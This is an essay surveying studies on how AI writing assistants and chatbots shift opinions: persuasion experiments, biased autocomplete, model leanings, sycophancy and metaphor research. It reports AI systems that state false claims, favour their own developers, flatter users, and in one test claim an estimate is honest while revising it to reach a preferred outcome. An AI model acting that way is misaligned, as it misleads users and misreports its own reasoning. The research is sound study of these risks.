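If a model's version of an argument persuades more people, its content may matter more than its tone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about political issues. The models used various strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

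The models were less accurate in some of the most persuasive conditions. Overall, 81% of their claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. More likely, a model instructed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

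Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, later tested models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The models were more persuasive by 4.6 points and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, they made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI.

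Across the human and AI conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75, where 1 is a perfect fit). People were also poor at noticing their partner's errors. Whether they thought the partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

In this experiment, the models used fewer hedges than the human persuaders, but also fewer intensifying words. Adjusting for both did not reduce the models' advantage, so the amount of content probably mattered more than firm wording.

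These numbers may not apply directly to an essay or a blog post, because both experiments used conversations. In the 2025 experiment, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model. The models' effect in the debating experiments also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later.

Facts don't always help, either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same instruction to rely on information, and on average it made no difference. For GPT-4.1, it cut the increase in support from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

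Prose that seems more persuasive may also fail to change what people do. The petition site Change.org introduced an AI drafting tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it reached Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues used this delay to estimate the tool's effect in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). The typical petition became 49% longer, and independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. But petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or attract a comment. The tool dates from 2023, and a petition's success depends on much besides its text, such as who sees it. Still, estimates of P should be based on whether readers change their minds, not on how persuasive they say a text seems.

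### The invented paragraphs, line by line

None of these studies tested analogies about AI risk, so applying their results to the invented pair of paragraphs about evolution is an inference. It could understate or overstate the effect of wording. Most readers already have opinions about immigration or the minimum wage, but far fewer have settled views on how AI training shapes a system's goals, so wording might influence them more. It might also influence them less, because a careful reader can check whether the two cases in an analogy are really alike.

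The two paragraphs are 89 and 88 words long, so the material added in polishing must have replaced something in the original.

| The person's draft | The polished version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution "selected our ancestors for leaving descendants" | It "optimised for reproduction for hundreds of millions of years" | Adds a length of time |
| "I think we could similarly train an AI system" | Training "follows the same logic" | A tentative likeness becomes a definite one |
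| "I'm not sure how closely the two cases match", because developers can inspect a system and stop | Nothing | The doubt and the disanalogy disappear |
| Nothing | Training builds drives that earn reward, and a mismatch stays hidden until the system is powerful | Adds a mechanism |
| "a reason to check", and not a prediction | "Our own history shows" what powerful optimisers do | A suggestion becomes a general law |

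Stating how long evolution took is harmless and makes the paragraph more informative, but it doesn't strengthen the inference, because the argument doesn't depend on the duration.

Belem and colleagues measured this kind of change to a firmer verb. Unlike "follows", the words "I think", "could" and "similarly" all signal that the likeness is partial. If the debating experiments are a guide, this edit alone may not change readers' views much. It matters mainly because it adds a claim that the writer never made and might not be able to defend.

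The added mechanism probably accounts for more of the persuasive effect. The draft makes one factual claim about AI systems, that developers can inspect them and stop partway, and qualifies it with "at least to some extent". The polished version makes five, all unqualified. However, Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims that a fact-checker could look up, so their finding may not extend to claims about what happens when a system becomes powerful enough to reshape its surroundings, which nobody can check yet.

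The mechanism could also raise W, because if mismatches do stay hidden in weak systems, passing an early test is less reassuring than it looks. A writer who has evidence for the mechanism should keep the sentence and give the evidence, while one who doesn't can keep the idea by saying that a mismatch "might" stay hidden.

Losing the disanalogy is the most damaging edit, because a reader who doesn't already know the difference will probably assume that the two cases match as closely as the paragraph implies. The general law at the end resembles the overly broad claims that Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries.

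A model asked whether the two versions mean the same thing can miss these changes. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested such checks on four models by planting a single change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly". The models wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding sentences had also been reworded, as they would be after any real polish. In one case, a model's response identified a change from "often" to "always" but labelled it "minor" and approved the passage. A short checklist covering certainty, frequency and scope reduced the wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. It is therefore safer to put each original sentence beside its replacement and ask specifically whether the claim has become more certain or more general.

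A defender of AI polishing could reply that clear prose makes a bad comparison easier to spot. "Training an AI system follows the same logic" is a clear claim that a sceptical reader can question at once, while the draft's "similarly" is vaguer and harder to challenge. The polished version also includes an explanation of how the mismatch is supposed to arise, so a critic can dispute a particular step instead of a general resemblance.

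This reply is partly right, and some readers will surely spot the flaws in the polished paragraph faster than in the draft. But clarity exposes only the weaknesses still on the page, and here the model deleted the sentence that pointed to the biggest one. Clarity also helps only readers who know enough to object. Participants in the debating experiments mostly failed to notice false claims about public policy, although they were in a fast-moving conversation and a reader of an essay can stop and think. Polishing might make the paragraph easier for newcomers to believe, even if it also helps AI researchers refute it.

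## Whose view the draft carries: the model's, the writer's or both

Replacing "could" with "will" makes the writer's own opinion sound firmer. A model may also change which opinion the text supports. Models have leanings, which are opinions they tend to express when nobody has told them which side to take, and these may appear in a draft. Models are also prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy. A leaning would move everyone who uses the model towards the same position, while sycophancy would move each writer further in the direction they already favoured.

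### An assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether co-writing could shift people's opinions on public issues, which was then an open question. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit discussion with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest, in two groups, saw suggested continuations from GPT-3 whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

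People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good for society. An assistant critical of social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. The writers' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. These shifts are small by the usual standards, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, but they followed a few minutes of writing.

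Haste explains part of the assistant's effect on what the paid participants wrote. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted the texts of people who took less than 160 seconds by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model, so they weren't simply pressing the tab key to finish sooner. Convenience also can't explain the survey results, since people can accept a sentence to save time without agreeing with it. Few participants were trying to please the researchers, because only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

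Few people noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Its suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of the people whose views they supported and 30% of those whose views they opposed. More than half of the second group called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't record opinions before the task, so they could compare groups but not track changes in individuals' opinions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Mor Naaman and three others tracked those changes in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes that paper's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

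In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had an assistant that favoured testing, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing alone. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect. Dolan reports that opinions also moved among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. That is surprising because people who refuse suggestions probably disagree with them, and in the earlier experiment, participants with opposing views accepted fewer.

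The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone didn't change. Some participants were warned about the bias before they wrote and others were told straight afterwards, but "nothing helped", as Naaman put it in the Cornell release carried by Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a sensible habit that the experiments didn't test.

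In both studies, the researchers told the model to take a side, which ordinary writing assistants aren't told to do. The results show that a one-sided assistant can change its users' minds, but they can't show how one-sided everyday assistants are or how long the change lasts.

### From recalling to judging

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) bears on why a suggestion might change what somebody thinks even when they reject it. It draws on interviews with 19 people who had just written about social media with the same kind of opinionated assistant. Each watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking at each point.

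Writers normally start by searching their memory for something to say. These participants did too, until a suggestion appeared, usually within a second or two of a pause. One of them said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Participants then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, often by a low standard. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Finally, participants adapted the suggestion with their own examples and phrasing, usually keeping its main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

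Two participants disagreed with the assistant's suggestions and wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still shaped what their posts were about. Most participants felt in full control because they could always delete or edit what the model offered, although they couldn't choose which ideas it offered.

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of including that topic in the post, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

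Those odds probably overstate the model's influence. The model continued whatever the person had typed, so someone already writing about bullying would tend to see suggestions about bullying. The differences between the groups are better evidence, because people were assigned to assistants at random. Since the sessions come from the 2023 experiment, they help explain its result but don't replicate it.

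Suppose a writer types "Evolution selected for reproduction, but" and pauses. A model can complete the sentence with a point about contraception, and the next with one about a trained system that pursues the wrong goal. The writer then only has to decide whether each pairing seems wrong, and a pairing can seem fine without evidence that it holds for AI. A disanalogy the model leaves out is harder to notice, because there is no sentence on the screen to disagree with.

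All this concerns suggestions that appear at the cursor. Someone who pastes notes into a chat window can finish thinking before the model's text arrives. But they have to judge a whole paragraph at once, and the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study seldom edited such paragraphs.

### Edits that move an opinion

A model can favour one side without being told to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, nuclear energy and gun control. They asked the models to turn the arguments into posts and improve the existing posts, with an explicit instruction to preserve the original voice and meaning.

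Software then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped any post that had changed sides, because they reasoned that its writer would be unlikely to publish it. The shifts they found were therefore ones a writer might accept. For example, Google's Gemma 3 moved most posts about feminism towards "in favour".

The models were also asked to write their own statements on each topic. The more favourable a model's statement, the more its edits tended to make posts favourable, with a correlation of 0.41. The square of that is 0.17, so a model's stated opinion accounts for about a sixth of the variation in how its edits moved the posts. On atheism, the models' own statements were favourable, but their edits tended to make people's posts less favourable.

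Some of the shift may reflect a general habit of making posts more approving, rather than an opinion on the topic. In one of the two collections, whose topics include both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, Gemma's edits moved posts in favour of every topic except atheism. However, the measure does seem to pick up something about opinions, because the shifts changed as expected when Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to adopt various ideologies. For instance, the push in favour of abortion weakened or reversed as the instructions became more conservative.

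They describe the effect of an edit with a simple formula:

y = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here x is the opinion in the writer's text, y is the opinion after the edit, and ν is the model's neutral point, the one opinion its edits don't change. The number m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the writer's opinion the edit keeps. If m is 0.8, each edit moves the opinion a fifth of the way towards ν.

Repeated edits can add up when people also read one another's posts. In an invented case, everyone starts with the same opinion, and a model with m = 0.8 edits every post. People keep updating their opinions, giving their starting opinion a weight of 0.2 and the posts they read a weight of 0.8. If x₀ is the starting opinion, the opinion x\* at which the group settles satisfies

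x\* = 0.2 × x₀ + 0.8 × (0.8 × x\* + 0.2 × ν)

which gives x\* = 0.56 × x₀ + 0.44 × ν. The group ends up 44% of the way to the model's neutral point, although a single edit covers only 20% of the distance. Real people don't put every post through the same model, and they also read other things, so the effect would be smaller outside the formula. But a forum where many members polish their posts with one of a few similar models has some of the same structure.

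None of the 13 topics was AI risk, and eight of the nine models were open, several of them small. The opinions models express about AI can help us guess which way their edits might push an argument about it.

### Models' estimates of existential risk

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question's wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access, and also chose the most likely cause from a list of four.

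| | 241 models, November 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean estimate | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of estimates | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did. Averaging each model's five answers hides some variation, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Kauk's reliability figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 6 points for single answers. Recent models agreed even more closely.

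Estimates also rose with the model's price. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) gave a risk estimate of 7.0%, and one priced at $16 gave 13.2%. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates but raised the upper end of the range they gave as plausible.

Whether 10% is a high estimate depends on the comparison. It is below the researchers' mean, which a minority with very high estimates pulls up. But at least half the researchers gave 5% or less, and a model that pulled them towards 10% would make them more concerned. The same model would moderate the view of a writer who puts the risk at 40%. The researchers also answered three years earlier and might give different numbers now.

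The models' answers were even more alike on the cause. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of them, competitive pressure for 10%, organisational failures for 1% and malicious use for almost none. The question may have encouraged this, since permanent disempowerment of humanity sounds more like something an uncontrolled AI would cause than something a criminal would. Even so, a model's view of what kind of danger AI poses could affect drafts more than its view of how large the danger is. Somebody who compares AI to nuclear weapons because they fear deliberate misuse might get back a paragraph about weapons that launch themselves. If reactive writing works as Bhat and colleagues describe, the writer may accept that paragraph because the danger it describes isn't wrong.

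Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters appear in 18% of the models' explanations, so the 10% may be largely an average of what people have published. If so, the model's leaning comes from the human debate with most of the disagreement removed. Someone who reads many AI-assisted essays could then come to believe in a consensus that doesn't exist.

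This survey is far from enough to support a claim about writing, though. It used a single English prompt that required a number, and nobody has measured whether models that give higher numbers also make people's drafts express more alarm. The correlation of 0.41 on other topics makes such a link plausible but weak, and the result for atheism suggests that the effect could go in the opposite direction.

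### Favouring AI and the companies that make it

Other studies have found that models are biased in favour of AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, report that when people asked for advice about investments, degrees, careers or start-ups, AI appeared in most of the models' lists of recommendations and usually came first. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%.

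Some models favour their own developer. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated stories about their own company more gently than stories about the others. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism. The effect is too subtle for a user to notice in one conversation, but it could matter to someone using a company's model to criticise that company's safety record.

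*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias in forecasts. Users asked for the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years, and mentioned that they were thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower chance when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In another test, the user shared a tweet arguing that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). Two Claude models rated the prospects of language models more highly when the tweet tagged Anthropic, although the question was about any company, not just Anthropic.

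These biases don't contradict the 10% estimate. Advice to study AI and a belief that AI might destroy humanity both follow from thinking that AI will be very powerful. A model with that leaning would resist comparing AI to a toaster, because toasters aren't powerful, but it wouldn't tone down an analogy to evolution. Loyalty to its developer could have the opposite effect, leading the model to soften claims that current AI companies are reckless. The two biases could affect different sentences of the same essay.

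A writer can't rely on the model to disclose that its own views have shaped a draft. In one test by Betley and colleagues, the user asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. An unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. In its written reasoning, Claude often said the estimate was honest even as it revised the figure until the good cause won.

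### When the model agrees with everyone

Sycophancy needs no opinion about AI. The model picks up the user's view and supports it, so its effect depends on who is asking.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how a brief conversation with a chatbot changed people's views on polarising subjects such as gun control, and how certain they were of those views. Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones made them less so. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. These chatbots changed opinions through their one-sided choice of facts, while their flattery only made the conversations more enjoyable.

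Those chatbots were designed to be sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that the same research found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. In the paper's own experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, on topics such as investing, sharing money and public policy. They first reported which way they leaned, then either consulted a chatbot or didn't, and then decided.

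The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Yet people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without it. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the opposite. A second chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, brought people together less, but it didn't drive them further apart than having no chatbot.

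The most likely explanation is that people learned something. Their choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and when a larger share of its arguments opposed their views. Even a biased adviser can mention a consideration the user has missed.

The participants in this experiment became more confident in their decisions even as the two sides converged. Their accuracy also improved on questions with a right answer, so some of the added confidence was justified. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. An ordinary chatbot made participants more confident but less likely to find the rule, much as a deliberately sycophantic one did.

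Knowing about sycophancy may help users a little. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who reason perfectly from what they are told. Those who suspected the chatbot of sycophancy became certain of something false much less often than those who didn't, but some still did. Real people may benefit less, since warnings made no difference in the autocomplete experiments.

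Asking for a draft probably makes the problem worse than asking for advice does. The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found depended partly on opposing arguments. If a writer asks a model to strengthen the case that AI training resembles evolution, even a model with no sycophancy would supply arguments for only that side. The writer then spends half an hour with the kind of one-sided facts that Rathje and colleagues found to make people more extreme and more certain in their views. This is an inference, because no experiment in this group involved writing an argument for other people to read, but it gives writers a reason to ask for the opposing case in a separate request.

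### A worried writer and a sceptical one

The two accounts make different predictions, and the editing formula can express both. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that agreement with a claim such as "advanced AI is likely to escape human control" is scored from 0 to 100, and that a worried writer's own draft scores 80 and a sceptic's 20. For a leaning, suppose m is 0.8 and the neutral point is 60. Tsirtsis and colleagues keep m below 1, but a value above 1 pushes texts away from the neutral point, which is a simple way to represent sycophancy. For sycophancy, suppose m is 1.1 and the neutral point is 50.

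| What the model does | Worried writer's draft | Sceptical writer's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 |
| Pulls towards its own leaning | 76 | 28 |
| Amplifies the writer's view | 83 | 17 |
| Amplifies, then pulls | 78 | 26 |

A model's leaning brings the two drafts closer together, and sycophancy moves them apart. When both are present, the two effects partly cancel. In the last row, the worried writer's draft ends up almost where it started, so the writer could easily conclude that the model had no influence. But the model would have changed the text twice in opposite directions, perhaps by deleting a doubt in one sentence and adding a different doubt in another.

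The evidence on drafting partly supports both accounts. Röttger and colleagues found that assisted writers seemed more extreme, which fits amplification. But heavy users in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* produced neutral essays, which fits a pull towards a midpoint.

In the comparison with evolution, a leaning near the models' 10% would make a very worried writer's paragraph more cautious, and amplification would make it bolder. If a sceptic compared AI to a toaster, the leaning would add a concession that some AI systems do act on their own, while amplification would add a claim that anyone who fears AI systems misunderstands machines. Any gain in persuasiveness from the concession might even be warranted, because it is true and the original left it out.

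The model made the paragraph about evolution bolder and added a story about systems that turn dangerous once they are powerful. It may have amplified a worried writer's view, or the changes may equally reflect a leaning of its own towards seeing loss of control as the main danger. One draft isn't enough to tell which. To find out, a writer can give the same model, in fresh conversations, an equally tentative paragraph that argues the opposite. If the model makes that paragraph bolder too, it is probably amplifying whatever it receives. If it adds new worries about losing control, it is probably adding its own view. The test needs several attempts, because rewrites can differ by chance.

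## What a comparison does to readers

When Geoffrey Hinton compared AI with nuclear weapons, his point was that rival powers should be able to reach an agreement about it. A viewer could also have inferred that only a few governments can build advanced AI, or that it does nothing until somebody gives an order, because both are true of nuclear weapons. Experiments on other subjects have found that readers extend comparisons in this way, and that they sometimes remember their own inferences as something they read.

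### Remembering what nobody wrote

Blanchette and Dunbar (1999), in *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, gave students a text about one of two political disputes, legalising marijuana or spending public money on stadiums for professional sports teams. For half the students, the text ended with a comparison. The marijuana text described Prohibition, when alcohol was illegal but people kept drinking and criminal organisations took over the trade. The stadium text described a recent ice storm in Quebec, when generator sellers raised their prices because so many households had lost power. Readers learned from one sentence that the two situations could be compared, and had to work out the rest.

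A week later, the students wrote down everything they could recall. Blanchette and Dunbar looked for claims about the target that the text had made only about the source, such as that banning marijuana leaves criminal organisations in charge of producing it. Of the students who had read a three-page text with the comparison, 75% included at least one such claim, compared with 25% of those whose text had no comparison. The second group presumably made such claims because some of them are common knowledge. Only 17% of the first group mentioned the comparison.

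By contrast, most of the students who had read a single paragraph (64%) remembered the comparison, but they were not clearly more likely than the control group to report its inferences. So the students who had read the most tended to remember the conclusion and forget where it came from. If this holds generally, a model that turns a short argument into a long one could make its comparisons harder for readers to trace. But each group had only about a dozen students, which is very few for a claim about the effect of length.

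The comparison had no clear effect on the students' opinions about marijuana or stadiums. With 44 students, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, so it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Misremembering a text is different from agreeing with it, and the experiment provides evidence only of misremembering.

*Representational Change and Analogy* (Blanchette and Dunbar, 2002) followed this up with four experiments that tested recognition instead of recall. Participants read about a target and then about a possible source. Later they had to pick out the sentences they had read from a list that also contained new sentences and inferences that followed from the analogy but appeared nowhere in the text. Participants wrongly recognised the inferences as part of the description of the target. They did so after different delays, when the target was unfamiliar, and when source and target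 had little in common on the surface. Reading times suggested that they drew the inferences while reading about the source, and not only when a test sentence prompted them.

Disliking an analogy's inference doesn't seem to stop readers from misremembering it as something the text stated. In two later experiments, everyone read a passage about the position of gay people in society, and half then read an analogy with the historical persecution of left-handed people. Those who read the analogy were more likely to mistake its inferences for statements in the passage, but the two groups did equally well on other kinds of sentence. Participants with more positive attitudes towards gay people thought the analogy was sounder, but their attitudes made no difference to the memory errors. By the same reasoning, somebody who finds the chimpanzee analogy ridiculous might still wrongly remember reading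 in an article that AI systems turn on the people who train them.

In all these experiments, the text announced the comparison. It didn't in three experiments at Northwestern University, each with 20 students. The students read nine short stories, knowing only that questions would follow. In one story, a wealthy widow dies in suspicious circumstances. Half the students read that the widow's niece flew in on hearing the news, and the other half that the niece had been in the same city and left. In a later story, a rich man dies mysteriously and his nephew George flies to Rio de Janeiro, but the text doesn't say whether George is going to the funeral or running away. Students tended to falsely remember reading whichever explanation matched the niece's behaviour. They said the text had stated an idea 72.5% of the time when it fitted the earlier story, and 25% when it didn't.

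Perhaps the earlier story had simply put the idea of fleeing into their minds. The second experiment tested this by including both explanations in the earlier story, with only one in the matching role. For example, a scientist in Peru found an odd-looking lizard that turned out to be a new species, and was later hired to study the effects of pollution. Students then read about a marine biologist who finds an odd-looking turtle. They claimed to have read the explanation from the matching role 58% of the time and the other one 31%, even though the earlier story mentioned the other one more often. So the structure of the story mattered as well as its vocabulary.

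In the third experiment, the later story included a sentence that either confirmed or contradicted the expected inference. Students read contradicting sentences more slowly than confirming ones (182 versus 137 milliseconds per syllable), so they had apparently already drawn the inference. Yet when the first group of students was asked about this, 80% said they had understood every story on its own.

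The stories in each pair had similar characters and settings, so the result may not extend to someone who reads about evolution in one article and AI training in another. Readers of an essay that compares the two don't have to notice the connection themselves, but they still have to decide how far it goes.

### A beast or a virus

Some writing about AI borrows only a word from an analogy, such as "alien" or "toaster", without developing the comparison. The best-known experiments on this kind of wording are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and asked how the city should respond. One version of the report called crime a beast and the other called it a virus, but both gave the same crime figures.

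They had already asked 28 other people what a city should do about a literal beast or virus. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. People who read about Addison proposed similar solutions for crime. The beast version led to more proposals for catching and jailing criminals, and the virus version led to more proposals for reducing poverty and improving education.

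| Experiment | Participants | Where the metaphor appeared | Did it affect the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 | In phrases throughout the report | Yes |
| 2 | 347 | In one word, in the first sentence | Yes |
| 3 | 312 | Only in a vocabulary task before the report | No |
| 4 | 185 | In one word, in the first sentence | Yes |
| 5 | 190 | In one word, in the last sentence | No |

Participants proposed solutions to crime in the first three experiments and chose which issue to investigate further, such as schools or the police force, in the last two. The third experiment suggests that "beast" has to describe crime to have an effect, since thinking of a synonym for the word beforehand made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took the fifth as evidence that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret whatever comes after it.

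Participants in the original study generally said that the report's statistics had influenced them most. Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the differences between people who read different metaphors as larger than those between Democrats and Republicans. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), a follow-up, found that the metaphors affected even people who could not remember which one they had read.

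If one word could do that, a language model that swaps "system" for "creature" would be a serious problem. But the result has been hard to reproduce. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original experiments had no version without a metaphor, so they couldn't show whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced readers. The report participants read also said that the city's "defense systems have weakened" and that it had "succumbed" to crime, which fits either metaphor and might reinforce it.

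Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem", and wrote a second set of texts without the supporting phrases. In two of their four experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before they read anything. They found no effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whatever the report called crime.

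Their first three experiments were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. They calculated that they would need at least 967 participants to have a good chance of detecting a small effect. They recruited enough for the fourth experiment and still found no effect. That calculation also casts doubt on the claim about first and last sentences, because an experiment with 190 people could easily miss a small effect.

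Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that people's understanding of one of the possible answers, apparently neighbourhood watch schemes, had changed since 2011. They also reanalysed the other laboratory's data and found an effect of the metaphor after accounting for people's current attitudes to crime. The effect may be real, but if it depends on such adjustments, it is unlikely to be large.

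### The average effect

The wider research supports a small effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, a meta-analysis, compared metaphorical messages with literal ones and found an average effect on attitudes of r = 0.07. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 put it at 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.12. Here r is the correlation between receiving the metaphorical version and being persuaded, so 0 would mean no effect. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula turns it into a difference in standard deviations:

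d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

This gives 0.14 standard deviations for the first and 0.18 for the second. One-sided writing assistants shifted their users slightly more, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If readers' agreement with a claim had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0-to-100 scale (an invented figure), the metaphor would add about 3.5 to 4.5 points.

Averages of this kind are a poor guide to any particular metaphor, because some metaphors persuade people and others do nothing. In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis pooled experiments on political metaphors with 34,783 participants in all, and also found small and inconsistent effects. Many of these experiments changed only individual words. An argument that spends a page comparing gradient descent to natural selection gives readers much more to accept or reject, so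 its effect could be larger or smaller.

The average also doesn't show how much of the persuasion is deserved. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* reviewed six explanations for why metaphors might persuade people. One was that a metaphor organises a message better. If so, readers may be persuaded because they have understood the argument, and some or all of the persuasion could be deserved. Another was that a metaphor leaves people with fewer counterarguments, in which case the writer has gained agreement without giving readers any more reason to agree.

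### Texts about AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports the test closest to AI risk. In it, 815 Americans answered questions before and after reading a packet of three articles. For 718 of them, the articles were neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. Half of these packets used human-like wording. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the counterpart read about "the mechanisms behind them".

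Human-like wording, such as saying that a program "thinks", implicitly compares the program to a person and leaves readers to decide what else the two share. Critics have long worried that it inflates people's ideas of what AI can do. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including whether people feared losing control of AI, whom they blamed for its mistakes and whether they expected it to replace doctors. Across both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of the wording on 12 outcomes. It was inconclusive on whether the wording affected people's views about AI matching human teachers.

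This is useful evidence that suggestive verbs do not always sway readers. The researchers acknowledge its limits. An effect could be too small for the sample to reveal, or could build up over months of reading. The articles were also neutral by design. Human-like wording might matter more in an argument that AI systems will turn against people, because a reader who pictures a person will also picture motives.

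The other 97 participants read the "Doomsday" packet, unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and serious harms from AI. One excerpt warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". After reading, participants took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit a change than no change, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

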